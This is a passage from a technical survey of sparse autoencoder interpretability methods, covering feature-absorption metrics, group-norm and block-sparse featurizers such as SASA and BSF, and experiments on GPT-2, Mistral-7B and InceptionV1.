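Atoms for "red triangle" and "blue triangle" share the triangle direction, so a dictionary full of such combinations scores high. A dictionary also scores high if the network's own directions for related concepts are close together, and the formula does not distinguish between the two causes. The formula is also unsuitable for atoms inside a block, because rotating them within their subspace changes their similarities to other atoms but not what the block represents. For blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi instead use the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in another.

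### Matching parents with children

To study hierarchies in a trained dictionary, researchers first have to find pairs of latents that stand for a parent and its child. Activation coverage is the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires:

$$\frac{\#\{x : z_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } z_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : z_c(x) > 0\}}$$

A pair qualifies if this share exceeds a chosen threshold. Masked cosine similarity, the usual search method, applies the same idea by comparing two latents' activations only on tokens where one of them fires.

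*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage can pair latents that share no meaning. One latent in the paper fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and names of weekdays. Coverage assigned it three children. Two were narrower time latents, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent also fired weakly on those tokens, and coverage counts any value above zero as a firing.

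Latents that fire very often cause a similar problem. One fired on 20% of tokens and had no meaning the researchers could identify, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents that fire less often.

Their remedy is an additional test, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and treat its direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true concept. The score of a pair is

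$$S_{\mathrm{res}} = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the atoms of the child and the parent. Both atoms have to point towards the child's concept, because a parent should supply the general part of it and the child the rest. The political latent fails this test and the two time latents pass. When Cao and colleagues compare whole dictionaries, they sample 100 parents and count the share of pairs in which both atoms are among the five closest to the probe's direction.

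Neither condition is enough alone. If absorption stops the parent from firing on the child's tokens, a genuine pair fails the coverage condition but can still pass the reconstruction condition. Coverage is also uninformative for an autoencoder that lets a child fire only when its assigned parent does, because every assigned pair then has full coverage. The probe is trained on the child latent's own firings, so the reconstruction condition tests whether the pair is coherent, not whether the child matches a human concept.

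### Readable labels and recovered loss

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. In SAEBench, a language model writes a description of the latent from examples that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are chosen at random, and four are chosen because the latent fires on them. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

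A guesser that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14 passages, so the useful range of scores is narrow. The test also rarely detects absorption. A latent that fires on S-words other than "short" will be labelled "starts with S", and the ten random passages will seldom include "short". A more basic problem, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, is that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models reached similar average scores in several settings. *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves the score out because others have questioned its reliability.

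Cross-entropy recovered, also called loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. The score depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss. In the residual stream that Gupte and colleagues tested, zeros raise it from 3.125 to 12.438, so an autoencoder that raises it to 3.234 still recovers 98.8%. For the output of the attention component in the same layer, zeros raise the loss only to 3.172, so an increase of 0.016 lowers the score from 100% to 67%. Scores from different places in a network are therefore not comparable, and values near 99% in the residual stream can hide real harm to the model's predictions.

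### Synthetic data with known features

With synthetic activations, the researcher chooses the true features, so no probe is needed to approximate them. One common score counts a feature as recovered if some atom has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. This score is sensitive to settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50.

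Recovery $R^2$ compares reconstructions instead of atoms. If $P$ projects onto the directions of one known feature and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert P(x-\hat{x}) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert P(x-\bar{x}) \rVert^2}$$

with the sums running over inputs that contain the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi report explained variance of this kind within each feature's subspace. Their data combine four of 256 features at a time, with between 1 and 16 dimensions each, plus a little noise. The score works for features of any dimension but does not detect splitting. A TopK autoencoder explained 92.6% of the variance of 16-dimensional features while spreading each over about 32 atoms, so they count the atoms or groups as well.

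Newer generators, such as *SynthSAEBench*, include feature hierarchies. The one Zhang and colleagues use lets them set exactly how much a parent's children differ.

These measures give different results for the same fault in the two-feature example from the previous section. The table covers the case where the child is rare, the probe for the parent finds $p$, and the probe for the child points along $p+c$.

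| Measure | Faithful: $p$, $c$ | Absorbed: $p$, $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and full absorption on $p+c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Latents needed for the parent | 1 | 1 |
| Composition | 0 | 0.71 |
| Activation coverage of the child | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction condition | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cross-entropy recovered and $R^2$ | 100% | 100% |
| Features matched at 0.9 | both | parent only |

The last row is misleading because the parent's atom counts as recovered even though its latent never fires when the child is present. If absorption is only partial, with $\delta$ below about 0.48, the child's atom also counts as recovered. A synthetic test therefore has to compare when latents fire as well as the directions of their atoms.

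### How far to trust the scores

Almost all published absorption scores come from spelling. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* points out that the original work tested only features of the form "starts with x". Absorption is easy to find in spelling because the labels are exact and each parent feature has thousands of rare children, but few of the concepts that matter for monitoring have these properties. The test also depends on the model representing spelling well. On all their tests that need labelled concepts, Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma 2 2B, and they suspect that the smaller model represents those concepts weakly.

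Two groups have tested word meanings instead of first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi apply the absorption test to ten families, including weekdays, countries and animals. Zhang and colleagues use noun families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and compare how well a dictionary's atoms match the parent's direction with how well they match the children's. They fix their statistic before testing unseen families and repeat the analysis with shuffled families. At one layer, their statistic did better on real families than on shuffled ones, but a simple average direction did not. Their test concerns children that collapse into the parent, so it does not replace the first-letter test.

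Thresholds differ between papers that appear to report the same score. Chanin and colleagues chose theirs by inspecting examples. SAEBench's published settings are as loose as possible, so any latent with a positive projection can count as absorbing. Dalili and Mahdavi allow at most three absorbing latents, each of which must have a similarity of at least 0.1, and together they must supply at least 40% of the projection. Under their rules, mean absorption can be lower than full absorption because the similarity requirement for the mean is stricter.

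The papers also disagree on how absorption changes with sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption as more latents were active, while in Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 comparison, mean first-letter absorption rose with the number of active latents for every type of autoencoder. The models and thresholds differ, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Only comparisons within one paper, at matched sparsity, are strong evidence.

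All of these absorption scores also use a probe as ground truth. They skip words that the probe gets wrong, and a probe can find a direction that the model never uses. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak argues that the standard metric reports too much absorption for a feature that is spread out and has no causal role. The post describes the effect as small and resting on one well-powered property, so it justifies restoring a causal check where possible, but not yet discarding the metric.

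The scores can also err in the other direction. A latent may miss cases that no other latent picks up, which lowers recall without counting as absorption. Under TopK, a latent can also be inactive because other latents have larger values, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls rank interference. Reports of absorption scores should therefore include recall.

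Designs that select whole blocks are hard to compare fairly with ordinary latents. Scoring a block's coordinates separately makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of axes within the subspace. Scoring the block as one unit avoids this, but gives it several directions to cover a concept, while an ordinary latent has only one. A block also counts as silent only if the selection rule drops it, however poorly it represents the concept. Dalili and Mahdavi score coordinates on first letters and whole blocks on word families. When they cut the block size from six atoms to two, absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4% on word families, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% on first letters. This would be expected if the size of the unit explains much of the family result, although larger blocks may also learn families better. Counting six ordinary latents as one unit would help separate these explanations.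 Dalili and Mahdavi's test of whether a code identifies the particular weekday or country is fairer in this respect, since it gives every model at most six atoms.

A score applies to only one trained dictionary, and retraining often produces different features. For a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2, mean family absorption averaged 52.7% over three random seeds with a standard deviation of 18 points, so a ten-point difference between single runs would be weak evidence of a real difference. Features that recur across runs are better candidates for real structure, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, recurrence does not establish what a feature means. A loss that favours absorption could produce the same gap in every run.

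## Group penalties: switching several directions on together

An ordinary sparsity penalty rewards absorption because it adds up latents one at a time. The group norm, the simplest structured penalty, adds up groups of latents instead. Divide the latents into groups that do not overlap, and let $z_g$ be the short vector of latents in group $g$. The group norm is

$$\lVert z \rVert_{2,1} = \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

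Each group adds its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared latents, to the penalty. If every group has one member, the penalty is the $\ell_1$ norm. If one group contains every latent, the penalty is the length of the whole code, and the code is either zero or dense. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) uses a slightly more general form, which gives each group a positive weight and can replace the Euclidean length with the largest absolute value in the group.

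The sum over groups works like an $\ell_1$ norm on the group lengths, so it sets many of them to zero. It does not have this effect on individual latents within an active group. An $\ell_1$ penalty pushes every active latent towards zero with the same force, however small the latent is. The group norm pushes latent $z_i$ with a force proportional to $z_i / \lVert z_g \rVert_2$, which fades as $z_i$ shrinks relative to the rest of its group. The resulting code is sparse across groups and usually dense within the active ones.

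### How the penalty changes a code

Optimisers often apply such a penalty in two alternating steps. A gradient step first lowers the reconstruction error and produces a provisional code $\beta$. The second step replaces $\beta$ with the code $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert \beta - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_{2,1}$$

The function that turns $\beta$ into this new code is the proximal operator of the penalty. For the $\ell_1$ norm, it subtracts $\lambda$ from the size of each latent and stops at zero. For the group norm, it subtracts $\lambda$ from the length of each group and keeps the group's direction:

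$$z_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert \beta_g \rVert_2},\, 0\right)\beta_g$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the block $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the operator multiplies it by 4/5.

| Block before | Length | After $\ell_1$ | After group norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (2, 3) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| (3, 0.5) | 3.04 | (2, 0) | (2.01, 0.34) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.27 | (0, 0) | (0.19, 0.19) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

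The group operator sets both latents in the block $(0.6, 0.6)$ to zero because the block's length is below 1. The $\ell_1$ operator also sets them to zero, but only because each latent is below 1. The difference is clearer in the second and third rows, where the group operator keeps a small latent whose partner is large and two moderate latents whose block is longer than 1.

Preserving direction matters when it carries meaning, as when two latents give the position of a month on a ring. The point $(3, 4)$ lies at an angle of 53°. The $\ell_1$ operator moves it to 56°, while the group norm leaves the angle unchanged and only pulls the point towards the centre. The group norm therefore still causes the shrinkage that affects $\ell_1$ autoencoders.

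The group norm also doesn't depend on which axes describe the block. If the two atoms are perpendicular and we rotate them within their plane until one points at the input, the code changes from $(3, 4)$ to $(5, 0)$. Its $\ell_1$ norm falls from 7 to 5, but its length stays at 5. Fel and colleagues point out that if a penalty treats blocks separately and doesn't change under rotations inside a block, it can depend only on the block's length. The version that uses the largest absolute value does depend on the axes, and at $\lambda = 1$ it turns $(3, 4)$ into $(3, 3)$.

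### The parent and child in one group

In the two-feature example, the faithful dictionary has the atoms $p$ and $c$, and the absorbed one has $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. Put both latents of each dictionary in one group:

| Dictionary | Code for $p+c$ | $\ell_1$ cost | Group-norm cost | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Absorbed | (0, $\sqrt2$) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

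Both codes of $p+c$ now have a penalty of $\sqrt2$, and both dictionaries code $p$ alone as $(1, 0)$, with a penalty of 1. Absorption therefore no longer lowers the penalty, but nothing favors the faithful basis either. If training learns the absorbed atoms, the parent's latent is still zero on "short". Only the group as a whole is reliably active, with length 1 on $p$ and $\sqrt2$ on $p+c$. The unit to interpret is therefore the subspace that the group's atoms span, and a group used this way is called a block.

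Even this tie holds only if the child always has full strength. For the input $p + c/2$, the faithful code is $(1, 0.5)$, with length 1.12, and the absorbed code is $(0.5, 0.71)$, with length 0.87. The absorbed code is shorter because atoms at an acute angle can reproduce an input lying between them with smaller coefficients than perpendicular atoms can. If a block's atoms have unit length but need not be perpendicular, the group norm can therefore be lower for one basis than for another for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Requiring perpendicular atoms prevents this, because the code then always has the same length as the vector that the block adds to the reconstruction.

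Perpendicular atoms also remove the incentive for splitting that Dalili and Mahdavi found under the $\ell_1$ penalty. Shrinkage under that penalty left a residual of size $\lambda$ along each atom, and a new atom could line up with all of these residuals at once. Group shrinkage leaves a single residual of length $\lambda$, pointing along the input. No unit atom can overlap with that residual by more than $\lambda$, so an extra atom inside the same subspace cannot lower the loss. On a circle of radius $t$, the group norm is $t$ at every point, compared with an average of $1.27t$ for two atoms in separate groups. But the norm is also $t$ at every point when two blocks span the same plane and each is used for half of the circle, so it does not penalise that kind of split.

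These benefits apply only to features that share a block. If $p$ and $c$ belong to different blocks, the penalty is again 2 for the faithful code and 1.41 for a merged direction. "Starts with S" has thousands of children, far more than a block of three or even 16 atoms can hold. The same reduction in penalty applies to any two features that often occur together, related or not, so a group penalty can merge separate concepts as well as keep one concept whole. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found single blocks that represented as many as three unrelated one-dimensional features in synthetic tests.

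### Block sparsity as the most probable code

Fel and colleagues justify block sparsity by deriving it from an assumption about how activations arise. Each concept occupies its own subspace of $r$ dimensions, and an activation is the sum of contributions from the few concepts present, plus noise:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D_g$ are perpendicular unit atoms, $S$ is the set of concepts present, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry. The subspace can have more dimensions than the concept itself. For example, a circle and a helix each have one degree of freedom, but a circle needs two directions and a helix needs three.

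They then assume that each concept is present with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. If it is absent, $z_g = 0$. If it is present, $z_g$ is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $\rho$ and volume $V$. The most probable code for $x$ is the one that minimises the negative logarithm of the posterior probability, which has three parts:

1. The noise contributes the squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$.
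2. Each absent concept contributes $-\log(1-\pi)$.
3. Each present concept contributes $-\log(\pi/V)$, wherever it lies in the ball.

Switching a concept on therefore adds a fixed amount, $\log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}V\right)$. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants gives

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12 \Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}V\right)$$

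where $\lVert z \rVert_{2,0}$ is the number of active blocks. The penalty depends on which concepts are present but not on where each one lies within its subspace.

Suppose a typical input uses 16 of 8,192 units and $\rho = 10$. The penalty is then $9.2\sigma^2$ for a one-dimensional unit and $14.6\sigma^2$ for a three-dimensional block. The block's penalty is larger than one atom's because the volume of the ball grows as $\rho^r$, but it is only about half the total for three separate atoms. A penalty that counts atoms is three times as large for three atoms as for one, so Fel and colleagues regard tiling as the predictable result of using the wrong prior.

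This derivation leads to a count of blocks, not the group norm. They note that the norm follows from a different prior, in which the probability density falls exponentially with the block's length. Under that density alone, a block has no probability of being exactly zero. The count therefore better matches the idea that most concepts are absent from most inputs, and the group norm is a convex substitute that is easier to optimise.

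The exact value of $\lambda$ is not very meaningful. The formula compares a probability with a density, so its result depends on the units of the activations, and a small enough ball would make $\lambda$ negative. More seriously, the derivation assumes the dictionary is known. It shows which code to choose given the subspaces, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that concepts occur independently, which parent and child concepts never do. The argument therefore supports using blocks for concepts that need several dimensions, but gives no reason to expect blocks to handle hierarchies.

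Block sparsity also differs from mixture models in assuming that an activation can be a sum of parts from several subspaces. In a mixture model, each activation comes from exactly one subspace. The model can divide its weight among several subspaces, but the weights represent uncertainty about which one produced the activation, not the presence of several concepts together.

### Four designs

Finding the best set of blocks for an input is NP-hard in general (no fast method is known for all cases), so practical systems approximate it. Fel and colleagues built three block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), autoencoders with blocks in place of single latents. All three have a linear decoder and allow negative latents. With a ReLU, a block of two perpendicular atoms could reach only a quarter of its plane. For example, it could cover only three of the twelve months arranged in a ring. Fel, Kowal and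 Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered in every variant.

**Vanilla BSF** uses a linear encoder to produce a provisional code for every block. It keeps the $k$ longest codes unchanged and sets the others to zero, which is TopK applied to blocks. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, and the squared lengths of a block's atoms must sum to at most 1. Without that limit, the scale of a block's code could drift during training and distort which blocks are selected.

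**Grassmannian BSF.** This design is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The atoms in each block are perpendicular and have unit length, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder multiplied by one learned number. It again uses TopK to select blocks. The atoms gradually stop being perpendicular during training, so the procedure corrects them every 20 steps. Of the three designs, only this one guarantees that a block's penalty does not depend on its choice of axes.

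The **Group Lasso BSF** has the same free encoder as the Vanilla version but passes each block through the proximal operator of the group norm, with a learned threshold for each block. The loss includes $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_{2,1}$. In effect, the encoder performs one step of the classical two-step method with learned weights. Fel and colleagues switch the penalty on only when the number of active blocks exceeds a target, because this controls sparsity better than adjusting $\lambda$ alone.

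All three add an auxiliary loss that trains the next-longest blocks to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed. This is a block version of a technique that Gao and colleagues used to reduce dead latents.

**SASA.** The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi applies the same idea to language models. Its gate keeps the $s$ groups with the longest codes, as in the Vanilla BSF. The main GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six atoms and keeps 20 groups per token, so 120 of its 24,576 latents are active. What SASA adds is a penalty on the rank of each group:

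$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$$

Here $E_g$ is the part of the encoder that feeds group $g$, so the matrix $D_g E_g$ turns an activation into that group's contribution. The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each of a set of perpendicular directions. The term acts as an $\ell_1$ penalty on the singular values. It shrinks weak directions towards zero, so a group with six atoms can end up representing a plane.

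This penalty applies to the weights and not to the code, so using another coordinate of an active group adds no penalty for an input. It also favors one block for a circle over two blocks that each cover half of it, which would otherwise tie, because the second block would add a penalty for the same plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature uses one group. On synthetic data, the penalty lowered the average effective rank of groups that stood for one-dimensional features only from 7.1 to 4.2, although a rank of 1 would have been enough.

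A rank penalty is attractive because nobody knows in advance how many dimensions each concept needs, and mixing block sizes is difficult. TopK selects the blocks with the longest codes, and blocks with more atoms tend to have longer codes. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, TopK selected the largest blocks too often. Dividing each code's length by the square root of the block's size made it select the smallest blocks too often instead.

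### Penalty or hard selection?

Most of these designs do not use the group norm at all.

| Design | Which blocks stay active | Are kept blocks shrunk? | Sparsity or rank term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | the $k$ longest | no | none |
| Grassmannian BSF | the $k$ longest | no | none |
| Group Lasso BSF, as published | those above a learned threshold | yes | group norm |
| SASA | the $s$ longest | no | rank of each group |

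For three blocks with lengths 5, 2 and 0.8, group shrinkage with a threshold of 1 leaves lengths of 4, 1 and 0. TopK leaves 5, 0 and 0 if it keeps one block, and changes nothing if it keeps three. TopK avoids shrinkage, but it can set a block to zero just because other concepts are stronger on that input, as it can with a single latent.

Hard selection also does not solve the most-probable-code problem exactly. If all blocks were perpendicular, keeping the $k$ longest projections would give the best reconstruction possible with $k$ blocks. But a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions must contain overlapping blocks, and two of them can both score highly because of a direction they share. Results about codes that minimise the group norm may not apply to codes chosen by hard selection.

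Even the one design with a group-norm penalty may not use it in practice. Chang and Krutsylo (2026) describe Goodfire's released BSF implementation in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, a method that trains Vanilla blocks using labelled objects in images. They report that the Group Lasso class keeps a block's entire code unchanged once its length exceeds the threshold, and that the loss penalises the average number of active blocks. With a threshold of 1, this implementation would leave $(3, 4)$ unchanged, whereas the group-norm penalty would shrink it to $(2.4, 3.2)$.

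In the original paper, Fel and colleagues define the activation function as the proximal operator of the group norm, write out the shrinkage formula, and give $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_{2,1}$ as the penalty, both in the main text and in the appendix on implementation. If Chang and Krutsylo are right about the code, the released method is a block version of JumpReLU rather than the group lasso described in the paper. It is arguably closer to the most-probable-code objective, because it counts blocks. Chang and Krutsylo also report that the released Grassmannian class learns a separate multiplier for each block, whereas the paper has one shared multiplier. Separate multipliers would let training favour some blocks when they compete for places.

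It is unclear which version produced the published Group Lasso results, and this affects how to interpret at least one of them. Fel and colleagues report that large blocks in this design leave most of their dimensions unused, and they attribute this to the shrinkage. That explanation can be right only if the code they ran shrank its blocks. If it did not, none of the experiments on these four designs tested the group norm itself.

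### Reading a block

For each input, a block gives both a strength and a position, while an ordinary latent gives one number. Fel and colleagues read the strength and position separately. The length of the block's code shows how strongly the concept is present, as the value of an ordinary latent does. On an image, this length can be drawn as a single-colour heatmap.

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so the individual latents are not a good guide to position. Fel and colleagues instead collect the vectors $D_g z_g$ that the block contributes across all the inputs on which it fires, and run a principal component analysis on them. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the contributions vary most, in decreasing order of variance. They display the first three components as red, green and blue. In one block for arches, the base of an arch appears red and the top green, whether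 the arch belongs to a viaduct or a church.

If a block's atoms are not perpendicular, the length of its code can differ from the length of its contribution. The contribution's length is the safer measure of strength, since it doesn't depend on the basis. Dalili and Mahdavi use it when they test whether a written description predicts a group's activity.

Principal components are directions of variation, which need not correspond to concepts. In the parent-child block, the contributions are $p$ and $p+c$. They differ only along $c$, so after subtracting the average, the analysis recovers the child's direction exactly. But if the parent has two equally common children that never occur together, the largest component contrasts one child with the other, and neither child has its own axis. Labelling that component as a single concept would be wrong, even though the block captured the right subspace.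 Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace does not automatically provide meaningful coordinates inside it, and they often had to work out by hand what the directions in a group meant.

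## What group sparsity has changed in trained dictionaries

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the most detailed test of grouped latents on a language model, using GPT-2 Small. They trained SASA, their block-based autoencoder with a rank penalty, on the residual stream at layer 7, alongside TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. Each of the four dictionaries had 24,576 atoms, was trained on 300 million tokens, and used about 120 latents per token (20 groups of six for SASA). The results are averages over three random seeds.

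| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Family absorption, mean | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Family absorption, full | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
| Cross-entropy recovered | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Interpretability score | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

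SASA's absorption is roughly half that of the best competing method on every measure, but its reconstruction is poorer. BatchTopK falls 0.3 points short of full recovery and SASA falls 1.3 points short, so SASA degrades the model's predictions about four times as much.

SASA's interpretability score is also three to five points lower. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a single description fits a group less well when the group holds several related values. One of their groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, with the codes for each kind of word in a separate region. But its five strongest activations in a large web corpus are all on names of weekdays, so someone who read only those examples would probably label it a weekday detector.

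The researchers also tested whether a unit that detects a family, such as weekdays, also encodes which member is present. For each of ten families, they trained a linear classifier to identify the member from the values of one SASA group or up to six ordinary latents. Accuracy was 86.2% with SASA and 68.9% with BatchTopK, the best of the other methods. With four groups or 24 latents, accuracy rose to 94.8% and 86.7%, respectively.

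This test favours groups. A latent qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples, which excludes a latent for "Monday" alone. An ordinary dictionary that splits weekdays into seven clean latents still contains the information, but the test ignores those latents. SASA's better score therefore means that it keeps a family and its members together, not that the other dictionaries have lost the members.

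### The size of the unit

Family absorption scores SASA by the group and its rivals by the latent, so the size of the groups may affect the result. In a smaller dictionary of 12,288 atoms with 120 active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi found the following:

| Atoms per group | Mean family absorption | Full first-letter absorption | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4% | 5.9% | 99.0% |
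| 4 | 36.0% | 10.3% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 9.7% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 10.4% | 98.4% |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder of the same size has a family absorption of 49.7%, so groups of two have no advantage over single latents on this test. The advantage appears only with larger groups, and widening them doesn't always help. With 240 active latents, family absorption was 36.6% for groups of six but 50.5% for groups of eight. On the first-letter test, the smallest groups did best.

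### Other settings

On first letters, a dictionary of 24,576 atoms with 120 active latents favours SASA. With 60 active latents, BatchTopK had slightly lower absorption on both measures. In nine settings, covering three dictionary sizes at three levels of sparsity, SASA had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in four and the lowest full absorption in eight. It had the lowest mean family absorption in all nine, but by only half a point with the largest dictionary and the most active latents.

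The difference between four and eight settings may arise partly because the full measure requires every main latent to be zero. When SASA selects a group for any reason, all six of its latents are normally nonzero, so a main latent in that group is seldom zero, whereas ordinary latents are not selected in groups.

The comparison also changes if reconstruction quality is held equal instead of the number of active latents. In the 12,288-atom dictionaries, SASA needs 240 active latents to match what TopK recovers with 60:

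| Measure | TopK, 60 active latents | SASA, 240 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy recovered | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Family absorption, mean | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| Member prediction, six atoms | 66.1% | 68.0% |

Most of SASA's advantage disappears. The difference in family absorption is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which is 10 points for TopK and 8 for SASA, and mean first-letter absorption is lower for TopK. Only full first-letter absorption is still clearly lower for SASA. This comparison gives SASA four times as many active latents, though it selects only 40 groups where TopK selects 60 latents, so neither way of matching the models is neutral. SASA can still reduce family absorption for a user who accepts poorer reconstruction. With 60 active latents, its family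 absorption fell to 5.5%, far below the lowest figure for any ordinary autoencoder in the sweep (26.5%), but it recovered only 97.3% of the cross-entropy.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA on Mistral-7B with an SAE published by other researchers. The full first-letter absorption rate was 4.4% for SASA and 17.0% for the published SAE, and mean absorption was 25.9% and 66.1%, respectively. But the published SAE uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, has twice as many atoms and activates about 285 latents per token, compared with 80 for SASA. Any of these differences could affect absorption, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of grouping.

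The Mistral dictionary splits months up less than the published SAE does. The researchers selected eight groups that respond to month names. Two of these supplied 67% of the set's activity, compared with 28% for the 12 leading latents in the published SAE. The average codes for the months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single group.

### Steering with a group

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether Mistral-7B uses the directions in a group. They gave it prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and changed the activation at the first "Monday". Removing the activation's component in the weekday group's subspace lowered the total probability of weekday names as the next word from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, the same operation lowered it from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the component in another group's subspace, or subtracting a random vector of equal length,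 changed the probability by less than two percentage points.

They then replaced the day or month with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the group's average contribution for the missing kind of word. At double strength, this raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Vectors of the same length from other groups or in random directions raised either probability to 11.3% at most. The weekday vector also raised the probability of weekday names in sentences written for months, from 0.1% to 43.4%.

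The groups therefore contain directions that affect what the model predicts. However, removing the subspace leaves nearly half of the original probability, so the model must also represent the information elsewhere. The addition test uses one averaged vector and measures the probability of any month, so it does not test whether the ring inside the group controls which month the model names. The controls also omit latents from an ordinary SAE, which might have steered the model as well.

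### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested their block-sparse featurizers on synthetic data. They embedded 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input was the sum of points from four features. They matched every feature to the block whose firing best predicted its presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed.

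The three designs reached average $R^2$ values of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK autoencoder reached about 0.53, even though the test let it combine as many of its best-fitting atoms as the feature had dimensions.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the data follow exactly the model that block sparsity assumes. More interesting is what happened when Fel and colleagues modified two rival methods that also use multidimensional units:

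- SMixAE, an autoencoder with many small experts, rose from 0.71 to about 0.85 when they allowed negative latents and selected a fixed number of blocks for each input.
- MFA, a mixture model that assigns each activation to a single region, rose from 0.38 to about 0.88 when they added together the contributions of several of its subspaces.

In both cases, recovery from the same training data was better when the code was a sparse sum of blocks. This is more direct evidence for the principle than the comparison with TopK.

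Grouping an ordinary autoencoder's atoms after training also improves its results. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes of their synthetic manifolds this way, using statistics on which atoms fire together. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared this kind of grouping with a Grassmannian BSF on similar data. Single atoms reached an average $R^2$ of 0.36, the best grouping method reached 0.65, and the BSF reached 0.77. When unrelated features tended to occur together, the grouping method fell to 0.59 but the BSF stayed at 0.77. Grouping atoms by co-firing can merge two concepts that often appear together, whereas a block also has to fit the geometry.

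It is unclear why this BSF scored 0.77 when Fel and colleagues' three designs scored above 0.9. Fel and colleagues report the best configuration from a sweep over block size, number of blocks and sparsity, which may explain part of the difference.

### Curves, shadows and robot arms

Fel and colleagues tested a Grassmannian BSF on a real network, InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose curve features were already known. Earlier work had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and later work found SAE latents that respond to the angles in between. Fel and colleagues trained the BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found a single block that stays active at every angle and reconstructs the whole family of curves.

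As a curve rotates through a full turn, the block's contribution follows a closed path. Fel and colleagues split this path into components that go round once, twice, three times and so on. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second component has the same value for two curves 180° apart, which explains an old observation that some curve neurons repeat every half turn. Enough such components can describe any closed path, so as a control they replaced everything except the first component with noise of equal strength. The second and third components then fell to about 0.04% each, so the pattern comes from the network.

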